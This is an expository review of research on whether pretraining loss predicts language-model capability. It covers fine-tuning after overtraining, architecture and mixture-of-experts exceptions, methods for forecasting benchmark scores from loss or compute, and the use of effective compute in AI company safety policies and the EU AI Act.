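The comparison of the three OLMo models uses one run per setting, and the default model came from an earlier project. But a single unlucky baseline can't explain the results across the study's five groups of models, which have up to 4 billion parameters. In four groups, the weight decay that gave the best reasoning after fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss, and in the fifth the two were the same.

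### Training for too long

Performance after fine-tuning can even get worse as pretraining continues. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) compares checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier open model with about a billion parameters, trained on between 40 billion and 3.1 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better on every test. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a collection of instructions and responses, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and 2% worse on science questions. It performed about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint.

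The later checkpoint was a better base model and presumably had a lower loss, so this isn't an equal-loss comparison. It is a stronger exception in one respect, because if fine-tuned performance can fall as loss falls, we can't tell from two models' losses which will be better after fine-tuning.

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to sensitivity, meaning that the same change to the weights during further training does more damage to a model that has trained for longer. The OLMo checkpoints alone can't establish this, because they come from one run and the learning rate was different at each point. The researchers therefore trained small models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and let each run finish its own learning rate schedule.

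Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights of each model increased its perplexity on web text, and the increase grew with the number of training tokens. Early in training, the base model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew, so the perplexity of the noisy model fell. Later, sensitivity grew faster than the base model improved, so the noisy model's perplexity rose. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same U-shaped curve.

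A simple case shows why such a reversal can occur. Springer and colleagues analyze a network of two linear layers, which learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s², but also gives noise another way to do harm. If the network's width is d and the noise has standard deviation γ, the noisy network's loss changes by at least

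2dγ²s − s² = s × (2dγ² − s).

Learning any feature weaker than 2dγ² therefore makes the noisy network worse. If 2dγ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 removes 4 units of loss and adds 1 through noise, while a feature of strength 0.3 removes only 0.09 and adds 0.15. The network learns weak features last, so if training continues long enough, each new feature eventually adds more loss through noise than it removes.

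Fine-tuning with a smaller learning rate moves the weights less, but may also prevent the model from learning the new task. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each new task, very long pretraining still harmed results on two of the six tasks they show for the 30-million-parameter model. On four of the six, the fine-tuned model eventually got worse at predicting ordinary web text.

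Seven-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no decline in the same experiments. However, that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and OLMo-1B's decline began at around 2,500. If decline begins at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, which the experiments don't establish, a 7-billion-parameter model would start to decline at about 17.5 trillion tokens.

The result seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose models became flatter and transferred better with more training. Springer and colleagues point out that those models had already converged, which models trained on web text rarely do. A model may become more sensitive while it is still acquiring features, then flatter once it has nothing left to learn. Either way, loss doesn't measure how well a model will withstand later changes to its weights.

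### Deep and wide models

In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) of ByteDance trained two models with 3 billion parameters on the same 250 billion tokens. One was deep and narrow, with 256 blocks, each containing an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The other had 64 blocks, each twice as wide. The wide model reached a clearly lower training loss, but when both were tested by prompting, without fine-tuning, its average score on 14 tests was 52.2%, against 52.3% for the deep one.

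The tie in the averages hides differences on individual tests.

| Test | Deep model | Wide model | Deep model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 61.4% | 57.8% | 3.6 |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 38.1% | 35.3% | 2.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.7% | 52.9% | 2.8 |
| MMLU (English exams) | 52.9% | 51.5% | 1.4 |
| AGI-Eval (exam questions) | 34.7% | 36.1% | −1.4 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22.8% | 24.4% | −1.6 |
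| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 63.5% | 65.5% | −2.0 |

Chen and Wei take the results on GSM8K and MMLU as a sign that depth helps with complex reasoning. This would fit Wei and colleagues' suggestion that problems with many steps need enough layers. But the wide model scored higher on AGI-Eval and MBPP, which also require reasoning.

The two models also trained at different peak learning rates, 0.006 for the deep one and 0.003 for the wide one. When Chen and Wei trained the deep model at 0.003, it scored 31.1% on GSM8K and 48.1% on MMLU, behind the wide model on both. Models of different shapes may need different rates, so using the same rate for both wouldn't necessarily be fairer. Still, changing the learning rate shifted the deep model's results by more than the difference between the two shapes, and Chen and Wei report the wide model at only one rate. The experiment is reasonable evidence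 that a lower loss needn't bring a higher score, but weak evidence that depth is the reason.

They found a similar mismatch with Keel, their own design, which changes how a transformer combines and normalizes signals between layers. At the lowest learning rate they tried, a standard model had a slightly lower training loss than a Keel model of the same shape, yet Keel scored about a point higher on average. The gain came from MMLU, C-Eval, CommonsenseQA and another Chinese exam, where Keel led by 2.3 to 4.6 points. On GSM8K, the two were nearly tied at 30.5% and 30.3%. So at equal loss, a better architecture doesn't always do better at multi-step reasoning.

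### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, the total parameters determine how much the model can store, while the active parameters limit how much it can compute for each token. Recalling a fact may depend mostly on storage, and working through a calculation may depend mostly on computation. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) concludes that experts improve memorization more than reasoning.

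The sufficiency claim would fail if a mixture-of-experts model's better memory lowered its average loss enough to match a dense model that reasons better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of tokens depend on facts and 1% on reasoning. The mixture-of-experts model has 0.05 nats less loss than the dense model on each fact token, 0.5 nats more on each reasoning token, and the same loss on all other tokens. The fact tokens lower its average loss by 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 nats and the reasoning tokens raise it by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 nats, so the two models have equal average loss.

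The two models can still perform very differently on reasoning. If the dense model's loss on a reasoning token is 0.3 nats, the mixture-of-experts model's is 0.8. On a problem that requires five such tokens, the dense model gets all five right with probability e^(−1.5), or 22%, and the mixture-of-experts model with probability e^(−4), or 2%.

Real models may not differ this much, but Liew and colleagues found that loss tracks total parameters more closely than active ones, which suggests how a difference could arise. If reasoning depends more on the active count, adding experts would keep improving the loss after it had stopped improving reasoning much. Predictions based on loss would then overestimate how well these models do on reasoning tasks. The direct test is to train dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same text, match them by loss, and report results on factual recall and multi-step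 problems separately.

### Why architecture hardly moves the loss curves

These exceptions seem to conflict with *LLMs on the Line*, which found that changing the architecture barely changed the curve relating loss on a common text to loss on correct answers. Part of the explanation is that the paper compared only dense architectures, so its result can't be extended to mixture-of-experts models, whose storage and computation grow at different rates.

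Two architectures can fall on practically the same loss curve and still differ by a few points in accuracy, particularly when answers have many steps. Suppose that a model's accuracy on GSM8K equals the probability it gives to one correct solution. The gap between 38.1% and 35.3% then corresponds to a difference of ln(38.1/35.3), or 0.076 nats, over the whole solution. If the solution is 100 tokens long, that is less than 0.001 nats per token, which is too small to see on a plot of one loss against another. This figure is only approximate, because real problems have more than one correct solution.

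Fine-tuning explains the weight decay result most directly. Ranking the three OLMo models by loss gave the right order on the prompted tests but the wrong order after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect, though. When Snell and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA models of different sizes, models with the same pretraining loss showed the same shift in threshold. Their models came from one family and were trained similarly, whereas the other study varied weight decay, which affects how the weights are organized. Loss therefore seems more reliable for comparing fine-tuned models when they share optimizer settings and none has been trained for extremely long.

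The Keel comparisons still need explaining, because they used prompted, dense models. Multi-step answers can explain a gap on GSM8K, but not the larger gaps on multiple-choice exams. Random variation between runs might explain those, since Chen and Wei report only one run for each setting. Part of the difference between the deep and wide models could also come from the tests themselves. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the deep model's lead of 1.2 points amounts to two problems.

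### How large the deviations are

An error of a few points at equal loss may be acceptable if parameter count or compute predicts performance less accurately. Most of these experiments hold both nearly constant, so neither would do much to distinguish the models. For example, the three OLMo models' scores differed by five points before fine-tuning. Loss ranked the models correctly, but parameter count and compute can't explain any of the difference. After fine-tuning, parameter count and compute would still predict no difference, while loss would predict one in the wrong direction.

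Chen and Wei's models also vary considerably in performance at equal size. They report seven models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 250 billion tokens, that differ only in shape, design and learning rate. Their average scores range from 49.4% to 55.5%. These scores would form a vertical line on a plot against parameter count, and nearly a vertical line on a plot against compute.

The paper's experiments on depth give a rough way to convert such gaps into scale. In standard models, doubling the number of layers from 512 to 1,024 (counting attention and feed-forward layers separately) raised GSM8K by 4.2 points and MMLU by 3.6. The deep model's lead over the wide one was therefore about two thirds of the gain from doubling on GSM8K and two fifths on MMLU. At exactly equal loss, the lead would probably be somewhat larger, because the wide model's lower loss should have given it an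 advantage.

Parameter count can be a much less accurate measure of capability than loss when training recipes differ, as with LLaMA-13B and GPT-3. For prompted, dense models trained on the same text, the known differences in performance at equal loss look small by comparison, though experiments from a single laboratory are weak evidence of how small they are.

In Liu and colleagues' artificial data, models near the minimum loss had almost the same loss, so loss explained none of the differences in accuracy, while parameter count explained much of them. In Springer and colleagues' example, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens performed like the one trained on 1.5 trillion after fine-tuning. This suggests that judging fine-tuned models by pretraining loss can give an error equivalent to about a factor of two in training length. Using compute instead would give the same error, because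 compute also doubles between those checkpoints.

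## Forecasting task performance through loss

Developers can compare finished models by measuring their losses, but to decide whether to pay for a large training run, they have to forecast the resulting model's performance from smaller models trained with the same recipe.

A two-step forecast predicts a planned model's loss, then uses that loss to predict its score on a task. The developer fits one curve from parameters and tokens to loss, such as the Chinchilla formula, and a second curve from loss to score. A one-step forecast uses a single curve from training compute to score. If the sufficiency claim is true, the same curve from loss to score applies to models of any size, which is a reason to use two steps. However, each step adds its own error.

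### How an error in loss becomes an error in score

For small errors in the predicted loss,

error in score ≈ slope of the second curve × error in loss.

Suppose that scores on a four-option test follow the invented curve

score = 25% + 75% / (1 + exp(10 × (L − 2.0))),

which starts at chance, rises most steeply at a loss of 2.0 and levels off near 100%. The table shows the result if the first step predicts a loss that is 0.02 nats too high.

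| True loss | True score | Forecast score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 26.3% | 26.1% | 0.2 |
| 2.2 | 33.9% | 32.5% | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 62.5% | 58.8% | 3.7 |
| 1.6 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.3 |

Errors in predicted loss are riskiest for a model that is about to cross a loss threshold. They do little harm while the task score is flat, but once the score starts to rise, a small error can make the developer expect an ability the model won't have, or overlook one it will have. In this example, the slope of the score grows from 13 to 79 points per nat as the loss falls from 2.4 to 2.2.

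The second curve is also hard to fit, because the small models all score close to chance. Replacing the 10 in the formula with 8 and the 2.0 with 1.9 changes the curve by at most about 0.1 points at losses of 2.4 and above, which no ordinary test could detect. But at a loss of 2.0, it lowers the predicted score from 62.5% to 48%. A developer whose small models all have losses above 2.4 could therefore predict the large model's loss perfectly and still get its score wrong by 14 points.

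### Predicting an average over tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) tested the two-step method in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* by training 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three corpora. Many were over-trained, meaning they processed far more than 20 tokens per parameter, in some cases as many as 640.

For the first step, they rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute C and tokens per parameter, M = D/N. If the two exponents in the formula are equal, it becomes

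L = E + (a × M^p + b × M^−p) × C^−p,

where p is half the original exponent. Over-training then multiplies the avoidable loss by a constant but doesn't change how fast it falls with compute. This made the formula cheap to fit. Gadre and colleagues used only five small models, one of them over-trained, to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. That run took about 300 times as much compute as the five small ones together, and the prediction was within 0.7% of the true loss. On a loss of 2.5, 0.7% is just under 0.02 nats.

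For the second step, they found that the average error rate over many tasks follows

Err = ε − k × exp(−γ × L),

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Err is the average top-1 error, the share of questions on which the model's preferred answer is wrong. A special case makes the formula easier to understand. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability exp(−L), its chance of getting five tokens right is exp(−5L), so its error rate is 1 − exp(−5L). Here ε and k are 1 and γ is the length of the answer. Gadre and colleagues fit all three constants because their average mixes many kinds of task.

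The slope of this curve is γ × (ε − Err), so a given error in the predicted loss shifts the predicted task error more as models improve. With invented values of 0.9 for ε and 1 for γ, the slope is 40 points per nat for a model that gets half the questions wrong. An error of 0.02 nats in the predicted loss then shifts the predicted task error by 0.8 points, much less than on the steep part of the single-task curve above.

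This step needed 11 times as much compute, because Gadre and colleagues added a 1.4-billion-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter to the fit. They then predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the RedPajama corpus to within 0.05% of its true value, and that of the over-trained 1.4-billion-parameter model to within 3.6%. The first prediction was probably so close partly because of luck. Without the added model in the fit, it was off by 10.64%, or about five percentage points if the model gets half the questions wrong.

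Forecasts for individual tasks were much less accurate. The table shows how far the forecasts were off, as a percentage of the true error rate, for models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on each corpus.

| Task | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.6% | 25.7% | 82.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 29.0% | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 16.8% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
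| LAMBADA | 15.0% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.9% |

If a model gets 30% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, a miss of 80% means a forecast of either 6% or 54%.

Averaging across tasks helps because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If forecasts for 17 tasks were each off by about 5 points, independently of one another, their average would be off by about 5/√17, or 1.2 points. But an error in the predicted loss shifts all 17 forecasts in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it.

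The choice of tasks also makes forecasting easier. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. This excludes tasks such as MMLU, on which their models were still close to guessing. They report that including such tasks doesn't invalidate the results. Even so, an average can remain predictable while performance on one of its tasks is about to rise above chance, so forecasting the average isn't enough for anyone watching for a particular ability.

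### Predicting single tasks with a ladder of small models

When Meta developed its Llama 3 models, it forecast accuracy on a single task, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, in two steps. It predicted the loss on the correct answers from training compute, then converted this loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to more tasks and reduced the compute it required. They estimated that earlier forecasts, including Meta's, used at least 5% of the target model's compute, plus the compute needed to find the best model size for each budget.

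The ladder has 16 models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the targets' combined compute.

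Bhagia and colleagues predicted the loss on correct answers, in bits per byte, with a Chinchilla-style formula. To fit the S-shaped curve that maps this loss to accuracy, they also used checkpoints from the ladder runs, which gave them about 1,400 data points. They counted the option whose text had the lowest loss as the model's answer. In the more common format, the model gives the letter of the right option, but models with fewer than several billion parameters can't do this reliably, so the whole ladder would have scored near chance.

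Across eight multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the larger one. On four of the tasks, they were within 2 points for both models. The table treats the two steps separately for the 7-billion-parameter model. The middle column gives the error in accuracy when the second curve uses the model's true loss.

| Task | Error in loss | Error in accuracy from true loss | Error of the full forecast |
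|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

On ARC-Challenge, the errors from the two steps pushed the forecast in the same direction, so the final error was larger than either one. On PIQA and Social IQa, they partly cancelled. A developer can't count on this cancellation, and it can make the final forecast accurate even if both steps are inaccurate.

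The choice of loss also affected the prediction error. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the loss on correct answers with ordinary language-modeling loss on C4, the error fell from 16.9% to 1.4% for the smaller target on ARC-Challenge but rose from 0.7% to 5.0% for the larger target on MMLU. They recommend using the loss on correct answers in general, because C4 may resemble some tasks more than others.

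They also looked for a way to tell in advance which forecasts to trust. Across ten tasks, including two left out of the main results as too noisy, they compared how much a task's loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of a small model with the error in predicting accuracy from the task's true loss. The correlation was 0.82, but mostly because of WinoGrande, which had by far the largest fluctuation and error. Without it, the correlation between the published figures is only about 0.33. Fluctuation can help identify a very noisy task, but it doesn't rank the other tasks well by prediction error.

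Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting accuracy directly from parameter and token counts. These predictions were off by more than 30 points on average for both targets.

### How often the trend is regular

An extrapolation from loss to score works only if the curve keeps its shape. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 of Gadre and colleagues' tasks and plotted each one separately against loss. On 18 of them, or 39%, performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

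- inverse, where scores fall as loss falls
- nonmonotonic, where scores change direction
- noisy, where scores improve but with a lot of scatter
- trendless, where there is no clear relationship
- breakthrough, where an S-shaped curve fits better than a line

The researchers sorted the plots by shape and gave no numerical cutoff, so someone else might count differently. An S-shaped curve like Bhagia and colleagues' might also predict some tasks in the breakthrough group. And because Gadre and colleagues' models are small, some tasks may look trendless only because every model scores at chance. The 39% therefore describes one set of models and tests, and is little evidence of how often forecasts fail for larger models. But it does show how much an average can hide. For example, CommonsenseQA, one of the 17 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' average, has a nonmonotonic curve.

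The sufficiency claim allows any relationship between loss and performance, so an irregular curve doesn't by itself contradict it. Two models with the same loss could have the same score even where the curve bends downward. The result can therefore be consistent with the perplexity-capability correspondence that Lourie and Cho helped to propose a year later. The irregular curve is a problem for forecasting because its bends can't be predicted from the small models.

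The choice of validation text also changed the trends. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama fell on the same curve for HellaSwag. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models had clearly better HellaSwag scores at a given loss. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, the RedPajama models looked better with C4 as the validation text, and the C4 models looked better with code. This is probably because RedPajama contains source code and C4 is mostly ordinary web text. Training on code lowers loss on code without helping nearly as much with HellaSwag.

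To see whether a trend carries over to another laboratory's setup, Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' models with 200 checkpoints from DataDecide, a public collection of models trained on different corpora. They measured the loss of both sets on C4. On CommonsenseQA, the trend was nonmonotonic for Gadre and colleagues' models and regular for the DataDecide models. The two projects used different prompts and architectures, and Gadre and colleagues' version of the test had fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend was visible in Gadre and colleagues' models but not in the DataDecide models, because the latter covered a narrower range of losses.

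Some irregularities come from mistakes in the tests. The software that Gadre and colleagues used had the wrong answer key for Social IQa, so Lourie and colleagues left that task out of their analysis.

### Using more than the average loss

One way to handle irregular trends is to keep the information that averaging the loss removes. Hu and colleagues' neural network forecasts accuracy from a run's earlier scores and the probabilities of individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points. S-shaped curves that predict accuracy from average loss had an average error of 3.56 points, even though they were given the model's true future loss, which a real two-step forecast would also have to predict.

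Most of the gain comes from the earlier scores, which also make the problem easier than the one the two-step method solves. The network uses scores from the first 20% of a run to forecast the rest, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but can't forecast one that hasn't begun. When Hu and colleagues compared pairs of partly trained models, the network correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, versus 63.7% for the S-shaped curves.

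The S-shaped curves did particularly badly on new model families. Their error on Pythia and on a model that is only partly a transformer was about four times as high as on new runs of the models used for fitting. These forecasts used the true losses, so all of the error came from predicting scores from loss.

Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, keep a single number but give some tokens more weight than others:

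weighted loss = sum of (weight × loss on token) / number of characters.

The two models that had equal average loss on the sentence about the bridge gave the year probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. If the year has a weight of 1 and the other tokens have a weight of 0, the models' weighted losses before dividing by length are 0.69 and 2.08. Unlike the average loss, the weighted loss shows which model predicts the date better.

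Ge and colleagues added a small scoring layer to an existing language model and trained it to assign the weights so that the weighted loss, put through an S-shaped curve, would match the benchmark scores of public models. They fitted the method mainly on smaller models and tested it on larger ones. The paper reports mean squared errors, and the table gives their square roots in percentage points.

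| Task | Weighted loss | Average loss on all tokens | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

Weighting reduced the error on every task except HellaSwag, usually by a factor of three to five. This is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because the text consisted of only 550 examples, nearly all drawn from the benchmarks themselves. The large errors for average loss therefore don't show how well loss on a broad sample of text would have done. Many of the models were also chat versions, whose post-training changes the probabilities they assign to text. And because the weights are fitted to benchmark scores, the weighted loss is partly a benchmark score itself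 and no longer measures general ability to predict text, though it may predict MMLU well.

The poor results for loss on correct answers seem to conflict with the work of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who found roughly the same relationship between this loss and accuracy across six corpora. Their models shared a tokenizer and an architecture, and none had been post-trained. Ge and colleagues compared models from many developers, and suggest that the loss on a few answer tokens is especially sensitive to differences in pretraining data.

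### Predicting scores directly from compute

The opposite response is to leave loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose the one-step law

−ln Q = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy, rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and A and α are constants for each task. If Q is 50% and α is 0.2, for example, ten times the compute multiplies −ln Q by 10^−0.2, or 0.63. It falls from 0.69 to 0.44, and accuracy rises to 65%. Another factor of ten brings it to 76%. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the law gives an S-shaped curve with only two constants to fit.

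They tested the one-step law in 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The models used for fitting were trained on 20 tokens per parameter and scored at least 5 points above chance. The one-step law missed by 1.5 points on average. Two-step forecasts on the same data missed by 4.4 points with a straight line relating loss to accuracy and by 4.7 with an S-shaped curve. In a separate comparison on 12 benchmarks, the one-step law missed by 2.0 points on average, and its largest miss was 5.6 points on GSM8K.

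Krajewski and colleagues attribute the disadvantage of two-step forecasts to compounding errors, and they write that two-step curves often fit the training runs better but extrapolate worse. Their averages don't support the claim of a better fit. On the runs used for fitting, the average error was 1.1 points for the one-step law and 1.7 and 2.3 points for the two-step versions. At least some of the disadvantage may therefore come from the particular curves they used.

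A one-step law can also allow for over-training. Krajewski and colleagues replaced the right-hand side with A/N^α + B/D^β, the Chinchilla formula without the irreducible loss. On held-out runs that were either larger or trained on 160 tokens per parameter, its predictions were off by 1.8 points on average. So a forecaster who trains every model with one recipe doesn't need loss to account for different combinations of size and data.

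### When the loss step helps

The error figures come from different tasks and extrapolation distances, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The table gives extrapolation distance as the target's compute divided by the compute of the largest run used for fitting.

| Study | Forecast | Distance | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Two steps, average of 17 tasks | 24 to 32 times | 0.05% to 3.6% of the error rate |
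| Bhagia and colleagues | Two steps, eight single tasks | About 80 and 200 times | 3.8 and 4.2 points |
| Bhagia and colleagues | One step, single tasks | About 80 and 200 times | Over 30 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Two steps, S-shaped curve | Up to 6.7 times | 4.7 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues | One step | Up to 6.7 times | 1.5 points |

The studies disagree about whether forecasting in one step or two is better, perhaps partly because they forecast over different distances. Krajewski and colleagues looked less than one order of magnitude ahead, and over that distance a smooth curve fitted to the scores is unlikely to be far off. Bhagia and colleagues looked about two orders of magnitude ahead, yet their two-step forecasts were about as accurate as Krajewski and colleagues' two-step forecasts over the much shorter distance. This suggests that the details of the fitting matter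 at least as much as the number of steps. Nobody has yet run both groups' methods on the same models over a long distance.

Loss has a practical advantage when training runs are scarce. Every checkpoint provides another pair of loss and score, so 16 runs gave Bhagia and colleagues enough points to fit the second curve, which converts loss to score. Fitting a law from compute to score requires finished runs, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is worse than a model that finished with the same compute. Forecasting in two steps also makes it possible to see which step caused an error. On CommonsenseQA, the ladder predicted the loss badly but converted true loss to accuracy well, so better loss data would help more than a different second curve.

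Loss is also more useful than compute when the training recipe changes. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models on different mixtures of the same sources. At equal compute, their scores on HellaSwag and BBH differed, so no single curve from compute to score could fit both series. Loss on a common text can reflect this difference, although the earlier comparisons between corpora show that the curve from loss to score may also change.

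Forecasts based on loss and compute differ most clearly when a training run goes wrong. If a bad learning rate leaves a model with a loss of 2.10 instead of the expected 2.00, the compute-based forecast stays the same because the run used the same amount of compute. The loss-based forecast, using the invented curve from the start of this section, would fall from 62.5% to 45%.

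## Effective compute and benchmark-based capability scores

Effective compute is the number of operations that a fixed reference recipe would need to match a model's measured performance. It adjusts training compute for the quality of the run and its recipe. Researchers can also ignore the training run and rank models by their results on many benchmarks. Both measures can replace loss as the axis for comparing models, although effective compute is often loss converted to different units.

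### Converting a loss into effective compute

A developer trains models of several sizes with the reference recipe and fits a curve that predicts loss from compute. The developer then measures the new model's loss on the same text and uses the curve to find the compute that would give that loss.

Suppose the reference recipe follows the Chinchilla formula with its published constants and always uses 20 training tokens per parameter. If a new model has a loss of 1.90, the reference model that matches it must satisfy

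1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/(20N)^0.28 = 1.90.

The solution is about 120 billion parameters, which corresponds to 2.4 trillion tokens. Training that model would take 6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × (2.4 × 10¹²), or 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and this is the new model's effective compute. If the developer used only 4 × 10²³ operations, the new recipe is 4.3 times as efficient as the reference.

Each loss on the curve corresponds to exactly one amount of effective compute, and a lower loss always means more effective compute. Both measures therefore rank models in the same order, and the evidence for and against the sufficiency claim applies equally to effective compute.

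Effective compute ranks models in the same order as loss but spaces them differently. In this example, a fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.90 multiplies effective compute by 3.2, but a fall from 1.80 to 1.76 multiplies it by 21, because the curve flattens as it approaches the irreducible loss of 1.69. Effective compute is undefined for a model with a loss below 1.69, since the reference recipe could never match it.

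Converting loss to compute also adds error. With the re-fit constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a loss of 1.90 corresponds to 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 12 times as many as with the original constants. The fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.90 then corresponds to a 9.2-fold increase in compute instead of a 3.2-fold one. A developer would face less uncertainty with a reference curve fitted close to the new model's loss, but frontier models are by definition at the far end of the curve.

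Effective compute depends on the evaluation corpus as much as loss does. Two models can have equal effective compute on web pages but not on scientific papers. It is easy to forget that someone chose the corpus, because effective compute looks like a property of the training run.

### Effective compute in company policies

AI companies used effective compute to decide when to test their models for dangerous abilities. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined it as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. The company planned to track it through measures of capability, such as loss on a test set. It committed to evaluating its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training.

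Anthropic set its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, with a sixfold margin in effective compute. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the warning at one evaluation could reach up to four times the warning level by the next. That would still leave a factor of 1.5 before the dangerous level, so training could continue while the company ran its tests.

The policy also required an evaluation every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. A schedule based on loss alone would probably miss these.

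OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough, but it did not define effective compute. If OpenAI had measured it with the reference curve above, doubling effective compute from a loss of 1.90 would have lowered the loss by only 0.021 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated about the same amount of random variation between seeds, so chance alone could have brought an evaluation forward or delayed it. Anthropic's fourfold increase corresponds to a fall of 0.039 nats.

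Both companies have since moved away from these triggers. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold increase but extended the three-month interval to six months, because frequent tests had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. It also dropped the sixfold margin because it considered the science of evaluations too immature to support a precise figure. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the change, called the new schedule weaker, partly because the company promised only to check "routinely" whether an evaluation was due.

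Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has no effective-compute trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model. The policy still uses a related idea to define a dramatic acceleration in AI research. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple over a year, together they produce a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years' growth into one, for a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

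The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, does not use a compute multiple to decide which systems to test. It covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, and it allows OpenAI to choose a checkpoint for testing during development. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyber capability.

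The EU AI Act uses raw compute to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations of cumulative training compute. That total can include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so it is broader than the 6ND estimate for pretraining. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the Act's requirements, relies on legal compute thresholds, while the company's Preparedness Framework does not.

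A threshold on raw compute does not account for improvements in the training recipe. With a recipe 4.3 times as efficient as the reference, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and stay below the limit, although its effective compute would be 3.9 × 10²⁵. But developers can calculate raw compute before a run begins, and a regulator can check it against hardware records without first agreeing on a corpus or a reference curve.

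### Loss figures for closed models

Outsiders usually can't plot a company's closed models against parameter count, compute or loss. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute in 2023, and outsiders have since had to estimate these figures for most leading closed models. Loss was at least as hard to obtain until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published some of the company's measurements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity, or equivalently loss, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

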